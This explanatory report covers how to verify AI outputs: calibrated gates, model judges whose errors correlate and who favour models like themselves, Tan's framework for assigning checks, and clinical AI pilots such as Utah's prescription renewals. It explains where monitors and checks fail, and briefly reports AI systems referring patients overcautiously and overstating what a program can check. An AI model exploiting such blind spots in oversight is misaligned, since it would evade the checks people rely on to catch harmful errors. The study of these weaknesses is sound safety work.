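| Competition mathematics | 69.8% | 73.3% | 0.343 | 0.308 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 85.5% | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| Trivia | 80.5% | 83.3% | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| Algebra | 93.8% | 96.7% | 0.272 | 0.263 |

Accuracy rose by 2.8 to 10.5 percentage points, and costs fell by 2% to 10%. The 10% saving is doubtful because the reported cost for competition mathematics implies that the cheaper model handled about 87% of answers, while the reported probabilities of choosing it were 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. At 55%, the cost would be about 0.34, almost the same as using the larger model alone. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain came from choosing between checks and how much from counting agreement among the model's attempts.

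On all four tasks, the new algorithm met the target of accepting no more than 20% of wrong answers, while the single checks accepted between 26% and 84%. Each run covered only a few hundred problems, so the wide margin in the guarantee for short runs matters in practice.

The two algorithms also treat the random sample differently. If the expensive check finds an error in an output that the cheap check would have accepted, Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm rejects the output. Hajihashemi and Shen's algorithm still accepts it, but uses the verdict to adjust the threshold. A hospital should withhold a summary that its doctor has found to be wrong.

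### A gate calibrated on past cases

Users of accepted outputs usually want to know what share of them are wrong. A hospital can put a limit on this error rate with a calibrated gate, a fixed score threshold tested on labelled cases. Suppose doctors label 1,000 AI summaries, and 800 of them score above a threshold the hospital chose beforehand. If three of the 800 are wrong, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted summaries is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, three or fewer errors would occur at most about 4% of the time.

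The hospital can't try many thresholds on the same cases and keep whichever looks best, because one of them may pass by luck. It could choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. Or it could start with the strictest threshold, lower it in steps fixed in advance, and stop at the first one that fails. The hospital can still have 95% confidence in the last threshold that passed, because it would end up with an inadequate threshold only if the first inadequate one it tested passed by luck.

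This limit, like any measured error rate, holds only for the model and the population that supplied the labelled cases, so a new version of the summarising tool needs a new test. The limit can also fail when neither the tool nor the judge has changed. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labelled summaries were wrong, so the gate accepted 3% of the wrong ones and about 89% of the correct ones. If the hospital then uses the tool on a ward with more complicated records, where 400 in 1,000 summaries are wrong, the same acceptance rates would let through 12 wrong summaries and about 531 correct ones, raising the error rate among accepted summaries from 0.4% to 2.2%. Random checks on accepted summaries would eventually reveal the increase, but only after some errors had reached doctors.

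The intelligence assessment can't have a calibrated gate because there are too few similar assessments with known outcomes to test a threshold on.

### Why the checks need different weaknesses

Suppose an output must pass two checks, one of which misses 20% of errors and the other 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 6% of errors (0.2 × 0.3). If the first check misses only errors that the second also misses, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of errors that both miss is:

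p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this example, a correlation of 0.36 gives 12.6%, about twice the figure for independent checks.

With two thresholds, the second check can help only with the outputs that the first one sends it. Suppose a judge sees 100 wrong summaries, accepts 5, rejects 35 and sends 60 to a doctor, who catches 70% of them. The doctor misses 18, so 23 wrong summaries get through. Even if the doctor caught all 60, the 5 that the judge accepted would still get through.

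### How often models share mistakes

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some UK business leaders already use one AI system to check another, citing a survey by the market research company GWI. In the survey, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. This shows a need for better checking, but not whether a second AI would have caught the errors.

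Models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

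More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for models having the same developer or design. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because two models that both answered correctly would be marked as sharing an error. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and comparing only models from different developers. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how similar current models are.

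Shared mistakes distort a model judge's verdicts. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, less accurate models looked better than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that, even after adjusting for accuracy, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although their accuracies on multiple-choice versions of the questions were 41% and 51%.

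Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine, so that panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

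Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families, a common remedy for correlated errors, does little by itself. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims, and used two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from mixing families, possibly because one model in their set-up checked answers that another had written.

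Individual pairs differed far more, with the share of false claims that both models accepted ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Testing a particular pair is therefore better than relying on the models having different makers. Testers can find some shared errors without labels by asking both models about a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This test misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong claim.

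Checks that use different evidence are more likely to have different weaknesses. A program that recomputes a dose from the patient's record won't repeat a model's misreading of the weight, and a doctor may know about an allergy that the record leaves out. Even then, the hospital has to test both checks on the same planted errors to find out how many errors both miss. If a judge misses 40 of 200 errors and a doctor misses 60, the number that both miss could be anything from 0 to 40.

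## Assigning a method to each part of a task

A one-page patient summary might contain a list of current drugs, an account of the hospital stay and a recommendation for what to do next. Software can copy the drug list from the record and a model can draft the account, but the recommendation is a doctor's decision. No single check suits all three parts, so Tan's framework, published in October 2026, assigns a method to each part separately. Tan designed it for safety-critical engineering, but its questions apply to other work too.

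### Six questions, in order

The first step is to split the work into units, each uniform enough for one method to cover it. For each unit, someone writes down the requirement and what the unit assumes about its inputs, then asks:

1. Does an established tool already do this, with evidence that it works, and would AI add nothing worthwhile? If so, keep the tool.
2. If not, can AI contribute something useful, and do the rules allow it? If not, do the work without AI.
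3. May the AI's output become the finished product? If not, AI can only advise, and an authorised person produces the result.
4. Is there an approved specification with a sound verifier? If so, the verifier decides.
5. If there is a specification but no such verifier, is there a calibrated gate, tested on similar past cases? If so, the gate decides.
6. If not, an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects each AI draft.

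The fourth and fifth questions are about checks that exist now. If someone could write a verifier but hasn't, the team can record it as a goal, and a person decides until it exists. Arrangements for human review must also be in place before the AI is used. A hospital that wants doctors to approve every AI draft should continue without AI until it has said which doctors may approve them.

| Arrangement | Example | What it guarantees | Fallback |
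|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool | Software computes a dose | No AI output replaced the tool's | A pharmacist calculates the dose |
| No AI | A doctor examines a patient | No AI output went into the result | As in ordinary practice |
| AI advises | An analyst writes an assessment | An authorised person made the judgement | The analyst works without the advice |
| Verifier decides | Pump software | Accepted outputs meet the specification | A few more attempts, then an engineer |
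| Calibrated gate decides | Account of a hospital stay | A limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, with stated confidence | A doctor writes the account |
| Person decides | New kind of patient letter | An authorised person accepted each output | The person rewrites the letter |

The fallback also needs evidence that it works. If the gate rejects 300 accounts a week and the doctors have time to write only 100, some patients will go without accounts even though the gate is working correctly. Letting the model try again takes less of the doctors' time, but it gives wrong outputs more chances to pass. If a check accepts 5% of wrong outputs and the model is wrong every time, there is a 14% chance that the check will accept a wrong output within three independent attempts.

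When a person decides, the review should produce a result others can act on. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote more than 2,500 words of documentation for one part of an old program. The customer's experts glanced at the first lines and said it looked good. The article recommends asking experts to confirm or correct each business rule on a list of those the agent found. This won't reveal a rule that the agent missed, so the article also includes a program that checks whether the documentation covers all of the code.

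### Comparing the new process with the old one

Tan also works out when adding AI and a gate makes results better than the existing process does. Let P(E) be the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI's output, and let q be the existing process's error rate on those same cases. Among admitted outputs, let η be the share that break the specification and γ the share that meet the specification but not the requirement. The share of acceptable results then rises by at least:

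P(E) × (q − η − γ)

In the admitted cases, AI outputs with an error rate of at most η + γ replace results with an error rate of q. Tan assumes the fallback in the rejected cases does as well as the existing process would have, so nothing changes there. The formula gives a minimum because some outputs that break the specification may still meet the requirement.

Suppose doctors now write 1,000 summaries, of which 60 are wrong. A gate would admit AI summaries for 700 of these patients, mostly the simpler cases. The doctors make 21 of their 60 errors on these 700, so q is 3%. If η and γ are each 1%, at most 14 of the admitted AI summaries are wrong, and the hospital ends up with at least seven fewer wrong summaries. Using the doctors' overall error rate of 6% for q would put the minimum reduction at 28, four times the correct minimum. If γ were 3%, the hospital could have up to seven more wrong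 summaries than before.

The formula requires that each result is either acceptable or not, that similar cases recur, that the gate admits some outputs and that every rejected case goes to the fallback. The assumption about the fallback is probably the easiest to violate. In the example, doctors make 39 errors in the 300 harder cases, or 13%. If they read the AI's rejected drafts first and are misled, their error rate might rise to 16%. The nine extra errors would more than cancel the gain of seven. Tan suggests withholding rejected drafts, although this doesn't prove that the fallback will do as well.

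With a sound verifier, η is zero. If the specification also captured the whole requirement, the new process could not be worse than the old one, however unreliable the AI was. But people can approve an incomplete specification, such as the dosing rule that leaves out kidney function, so approval doesn't show that γ is zero.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. Seven fewer wrong summaries would not be an improvement if the old errors were mostly wrong dates and the new ones were missing allergies. The formula also leaves out cost, so a hospital might reasonably accept no gain in quality if the new process saved enough of its doctors' time. To estimate q, the hospital would still need doctors to write summaries for a sample of the cases the gate admits.

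### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The task was to model a 2.4-metre aluminium segment and assess whether it could carry certain loads. Tan divided this into 17 units:

| Arrangement | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier decides | 1 | Writing the program that generates the spar's shape |
| Keep the tool | 6 | Calculating stresses |
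| Person decides on an AI draft | 4 | Setting the acceptance criteria |
| AI advises | 6 | Interpreting the results |

No unit had a calibrated gate, because the design was a one-off.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the design program without access to the verifier. The verifier ran the program and measured the resulting shape, allowing position errors of up to a thousandth of a millimetre. The design passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. Tan had no proof that the verifier was sound, but in earlier tests it had rejected all 15 deliberately altered designs, including one with a hole moved by a millimetre. If the model had failed three times, an engineer would have written a program that had to pass the same checks.

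The stress results were less clear. Engineers estimate stress by dividing a part into a mesh of small elements, and the estimate should settle as the elements get smaller. Tan's criteria, fixed in advance, required the stress to be below the metal's limit and to differ by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. In the flanges, the strips along the top and bottom of the spar, the highest relevant stress rose from 182.6 megapascals on the medium mesh to 246.5 on the fine mesh, a difference of 26% of the fine-mesh value. The fine-mesh stress was only 53% of the 469-megapascal limit, but the calculations didn't show where the rise would stop. The evaluation program therefore passed none of the four stress criteria, and they went to engineering judgement. Tan left them unresolved and postponed further modelling.

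Part of the problem was that the specification excluded only the clamped end of the spar, where Tan had expected an unreliable stress peak. Another peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load acts. In a later calculation that left out both ends, the flange stress changed by only 0.2%. Tan kept the original verdict because a rule that people can rewrite after seeing the result gives little protection. Stress in the spar's stiffeners remained unresolved even when Tan left out the areas next to the flanges.

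Tan created the framework, ran the one case and judged it. That case can show that the procedure is workable and that a rule fixed in advance can prevent approval despite a favourable number. It can't show, and Tan doesn't claim it shows, how often AI designs would pass, whether other engineers would divide the work the same way, or whether the procedure saves time.

Tan's audit of an earlier run of the same analysis may be more useful to other organisations. The records of that run described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed that they were unrecorded human judgements. None of the 22 items in the audit had all the evidence that its arrangement required. The records therefore couldn't support the claims made for the engineering, although the engineering may still have been right.

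Language models also tend to overstate what a program can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested models on 73 rules from an AI agent that works on credit decisions. Every model too often treated rules that need judgement as ones a program could check, though the size of the effect is uncertain because only 24 of the rules needed judgement. People should therefore answer Tan's questions before a system goes into use, rather than leave a model to answer them case by case.

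### The dispute over ranking

A person can consider things that no program covers, but published rankings of verification methods don't always put human review at the top. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) puts programs with fixed verdicts at the top of its five levels, model judges fourth and human approval last, which it describes as "supervision, not a check". In Microsoft's levels for documenting old code, an expert reviews one part of the code at level 1 and every business rule, or a representative sample, at level 3. Level 5 is an automated comparison with the live system.

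These ladders differ because they rank different things. The coding guide puts objective checks that can run unattended first, while Microsoft's levels mostly rise with how much work the check takes to build. Putting people at the top makes sense if the ladder ranks authority, but Tan rejects a single scale because authority and correctness are different things. For example, a proof that pump software respects its flow limit and a doctor's signature authorising the pump's use can't replace each other.

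Tan supports the conclusion that, for the same specification, a sound verifier has a lower error rate among accepted outputs than any gate that sometimes makes mistakes, though it may accept fewer outputs. This comparison doesn't apply when the specifications differ. For example, a perfect check that every drug appears in a summary isn't necessarily better than a calibrated gate that covers the whole page.

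Experiments can also give a misleading ranking of verification methods. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automated checks with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a model judge agreed on 95. This supports using a program where it can test the result directly. However, the program could inspect the application's state after the task, while the judge relied on screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, so some of the difference probably came from the program's better evidence. The experiment also can't show whether programs check results better than people do, because it treated the human verdicts as correct.

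A team can combine checks by letting one veto another, without ranking them. In the system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a fixed rule's rejection overrides a model judge's approval. This works well when the rule tests for something every acceptable output must have. But fixed rules can be wrong too, like the software tests that rejected correct code for lacking details nobody had asked for. A person should therefore look at a sample of the rejected outputs.

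### Guarding a part that nobody can fully trust

Engineers often have to use a component whose reliability they can't establish. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends designing the rest of the system to compensate. One option is a guard, a simpler and well-tested component that checks the AI's behaviour while the system runs. The other is a second, independently developed component whose results the system compares with the AI's.

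A guard is most useful when a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Engineers can build one without understanding how the AI works. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a nuclear plant's protection system can monitor a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without a detailed model of the reactor core. On the infusion pump, a separate sensor could measure the actual flow and stop the motor if it exceeds 50 ml an hour. This would also catch a faulty motor, which a proof about the software would miss. But stopping the pump can harm a patient who depends on the drug, so the guard also needs an alarm and someone nearby to respond.

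A second, independent component usually makes a system more reliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is very hard to say by how much, because the two may fail on the same cases. The second component therefore improves safety more than it improves engineers' confidence in the system. A guard can improve both, because engineers can test the guard itself or prove it correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues for "safe use of AI" instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. This is sound advice for the pump, where engineers can state the limit and measure the flow. It is harder to apply to general office work or research, where people often can't specify what a correct result is, as the paper acknowledges. The guard for such work will probably need AI too, and the paper says such a guard should be different from the system it monitors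 and demonstrably more reliable.

### When every part passes but the whole fails

Suppose software copies a patient's drug list on Monday, a doctor stops one of the drugs on Tuesday, and a model writes an accurate account of the stay on Wednesday. The list and the account each match the records they came from, but when they appear on one page, the next doctor sees the same drug listed as current and described as stopped. Someone has to check the assembled page, or at least make sure that all its parts use the same version of the record.

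Splitting the work can also leave gaps between the checks. If a hospital tells its doctors to read only the account because programs check everything else, nobody may notice that an urgent test result is missing from the page. Tan therefore requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, but that evidence is usually a matter of judgement. The framework does not calculate how errors spread from one unit to the next or how safe the whole system is.

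Experience in aviation suggests this limitation is serious. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the system failures to the requirements themselves. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control system, where the safety analysis had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor.

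### Matching checks to tasks

The verification method depends mainly on what kind of answer the task has, and the cost of an error determines how far to strengthen it. A higher cost justifies stricter thresholds, a second check with different weaknesses, and a fallback that stops or hands over the work instead of trying again.

| Part of the task | Cost of an error | Primary check | Second check | Fallback |
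|---|---|---|---|---|
| An established tool gives the answer | Any | The tool's own validation | Range checks on its inputs | Calculation by hand |
| Exact rules, easy to redo | Low | Executable check | Occasional spot checks | A few more attempts |
| Exact limit, too many inputs to test | Severe | Formal proof | Guard that measures the real effect | Safe state and an alarm |
| Written criteria, many labelled cases | Moderate | Calibrated gate | Fixed rules for critical items, random expert checks | An expert does the work without seeing the draft |
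| Written criteria, few labelled cases | Moderate or high | Expert review of every output | Fixed rules for figures and sources | The expert rewrites it |
| An action that nobody can undo | Severe | Fixed rules that block forbidden actions | Approval by an authorised person | No action |
| A one-off judgement with no answer in time | High | An expert's own judgement, with AI as advice | Independent second judgement and a check of the sources | A statement of what remains uncertain |
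| A matter of taste | Low | The user's own opinion | None | Another version |

A unit can move from one row to another. When a hospital starts using a new summarising tool, it has few labelled cases, so a doctor has to review every summary. If the hospital keeps the doctors' verdicts and has other doctors recheck a sample, it will eventually have enough cases to calibrate a gate. After a major change to the model, doctors have to review every summary again until there are enough new cases.

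## Clinical uses

Hospitals and clinics use AI for tasks ranging from calculating doses to renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The likely errors vary by task, as does the chance that someone will notice one before it harms a patient.

### Dosing and contraindication rules

The usual dosing errors are a wrong weight or unit, a missed kidney problem, and a dangerous combination of drugs. Any of them can kill a patient within hours. Fixed rules work well for checking for these errors, and CIV-Bench showed that a solver can find every gap in a set of them.

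Hospitals have used simpler rules in their prescribing software for decades, so there is evidence of how well these rules work in practice. In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018*, Classen and colleagues (2020) report results from a test in which hospital staff enter dangerous orders for fictional patients and count how many trigger a warning. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. In 2018, it was 86% for basic checks, such as drug allergies, but only 46% for advanced ones, such as those that depend on laboratory results. Even a correct rule gives no warning if the hospital hasn't switched it on or the software doesn't receive the blood test result it needs.

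Rules also produce false rejects. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts didn't matter for the patient, but a doctor who dismisses most warnings may also dismiss an important one. A hospital that lets AI draft orders should probably block a short list of dangerous ones and show fewer warnings about the rest.

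### Notes and record summaries

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It can add something nobody said or omit something important, and the next clinician may act on either mistake.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. They counted an error as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

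| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The percentages make both problems look small. They aren't comparable, because one is a share of the note and the other is a share of everything said in the room. The last row is more useful to a hospital, since it shows that major omissions were more than three times as common as major inventions, although the omissions may have been concentrated in a minority of notes. The researchers tried several ways of instructing the model, so a finished product could do better or worse. They started from transcripts, so their figures exclude speech recognition errors.

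Trials of AI scribes in clinics have mostly measured time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, relied on the physicians' own reports to assess accuracy. The physicians reported occasional clinically significant mistakes, but their reports are not enough to calculate an error rate.

Tracing sentences to their sources catches invented details but not omissions. Doctors can spot some omissions from memory if they read the note straight after the consultation, but not if they receive a summary of a 300-page record. For such summaries, a program should at least check the text against the allergies, current drugs and pending tests in the record.

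### Triage and diagnostic advice

An AI can harm a patient by recommending a dangerous drug or by failing to recommend an urgent scan. *First, Do NOHARM* (2025) measured both kinds of error in 31 models, using 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated the possible actions. Depending on the model, up to 22% of cases involved potentially severe harm, and omissions accounted for about 77% of the harmful errors. A reviewer who checks only whether each recommendation is safe would miss most of these errors.

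The largest prospective study of such advice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician forms a judgement first but doesn't have to do the task twice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. By the study's estimate, AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

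That is a large benefit, partly because errors were common to begin with. But the reviewers judged written records, so better record-keeping may explain some of the difference. When patients were asked, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

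Results are worse when patients use the AI themselves. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in a written scenario and where to seek care. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people without them. Some left out details, and others didn't follow a correct suggestion. HealthBench and similar tests would not reveal this problem because they grade the model's answer.

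### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system can extend a clinician's existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules for 12 months.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how a chatbot handles prescription renewals. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system then checks Surescripts, a record of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, the chatbot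 asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
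| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 separate filled prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to phase 2. Separate counts make sense because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about blood thinners. But 250 is still a small number. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, the chance of seeing no such case would be 78% in the first 250 renewals and 29% in the first 1,250. In phase 3, if ten renewals in a month were harmful, a 10% sample would miss all ten 35% of the time, and a 5% sample would miss them all 60% of the time.

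#### Which drugs the pilot leaves out

The state has removed butalbital, which is used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the original list of 192 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list included three drugs for which the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would need current results on file before a renewal, and patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

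The memorandum also lists information missing from Surescripts, including blood pressure, laboratory results and hospital letters. A drug that a hospital doctor stopped last week can therefore still look current. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record but recommended only encouraging it, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider and a requirement might exclude many from the service.

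Its main defence is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue, and pharmacists in most states can extend some prescriptions from the pharmacy's records alone. Refusing a renewal can also do harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, but it doesn't show how many of them easier renewals would prevent. The office concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient, and that missing history matters most in long-term illness.

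Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that prescription renewals often need individual judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed. This is a fair objection to renewing blood thinners based on a patient's answers to a chatbot, but it is weaker for allergy tablets.

#### What the public results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports percentages from the first five months. The sample was small, but for every 1,000 requests they would come to:

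| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| – neither doctor found renewal appropriate | about 22 |
| AI referred the patient to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| – doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. More importantly, they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information omitted a new diagnosis, both doctors could approve the renewal and the case would count as a success.

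The State of Utah reports in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that an outside evaluation has begun. It will be more informative if the doctors doing it can consult the patient's full record.

Utah has set a stricter standard for another company, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's original agreement uses the rate at which doctors agree with its system as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's requirements.

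About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that users could deliberately exploit, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The lack of reported serious incidents is weak evidence that autonomous renewal is safe, because doctors were still approving every prescription. They were still doing so in July, when Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

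#### Oversight and blame

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The state kept the pilot running and later set up a working group with the board.

It is less clear who is responsible for a mistake. A licensed doctor's name goes on every renewal, but under the original agreement the state won't discipline a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice, and the policy office proposed deleting that clause. Health-law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility a doctor would.

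ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a later Utah pilot in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it excludes severe acne. A wrong choice is usually easy to reverse, so prescribing for acne may be a safer way to test autonomy than renewing a blood thinner prescription, even though it involves a diagnosis.

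### What regulators require

US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decisions and let the professional review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on them. A model that names a diagnosis without giving reasons doesn't qualify because its basis can't be reviewed, but a dose calculator can if it shows the patient's weight, the dosing rule and the arithmetic.

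The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Earlier guidance favoured software that offered several options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still matters that clinicians can review the basis for the advice, and urgent advice may not qualify because they have no time to do so. The legal test is whether a clinician can check the advice, but the experiments on automation bias show that many won't, or will check and still be misled. A company relying on the exemption should therefore test how clinicians perform with the software, including on cases where the software is wrong.

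Doctronic and Nolla Health fit the exemption poorly because their systems deal directly with patients and are meant eventually to act before any doctor reviews the case. Nolla's system also analyses photographs of faces. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether its system is a medical device and needs FDA review, since a state can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot.

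A company whose AI counts as a device can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, their risks, and how it will test each one. The company can then make those changes without a new application if they pass the tests and the device keeps its intended use. Retraining a model on new scans might fit such a plan, but letting it prescribe would not. Such a plan partly solves the problem that an error rate applies only to the version tested.

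EU and US rules differ most on clinical advice. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least a class IIa device, which requires an assessment by an independent body. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Showing the clinician the basis of the advice doesn't remove the requirement. A tool could therefore enter the US market without FDA review but need outside assessment in Europe.

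Under both systems, the evidence needed depends on the software's intended use. Software that only transcribes a consultation needs evidence that the transcript is accurate and complete. Software that also suggests diagnoses needs further evidence about missed diseases and about what clinicians do with the suggestions. If the software acts alone, someone has to follow what happens to patients, because agreement with doctors who see only the software's own notes isn't enough.

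### One patient going home

An 81-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg is leaving hospital after doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. A language model drafts a summary for her family doctor and a prescription for apixaban, which prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely.

The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. It falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of three conditions hold: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. The model writes 5 mg for a patient because her creatinine is normal. A program reads her age and weight from the record, finds that she meets both of those conditions, and rejects the dose. The model corrects it to 2.5 mg.

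The hospital also has a contraindication rule. Its software must block apixaban if the record shows active bleeding or a drug that raises the risk of bleeding, such as ibuprofen, or if either field is blank. A solver found that the engineers' first version of the rule treated a blank drug list as "no other drugs". After they fixed this, the solver proved that no combination of inputs would let a forbidden order through. The woman's record shows no bleeding and lists no such drug, so the order goes on to the doctor.

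The model has to attach a passage from the patient's record to every sentence of its summary. The model writes that the patient has had no falls, but the passage it attaches describes a fall in March, and a reviewer corrects the sentence. A program that checks the record against the summary finds that the summary leaves out a blood test whose result is still pending.

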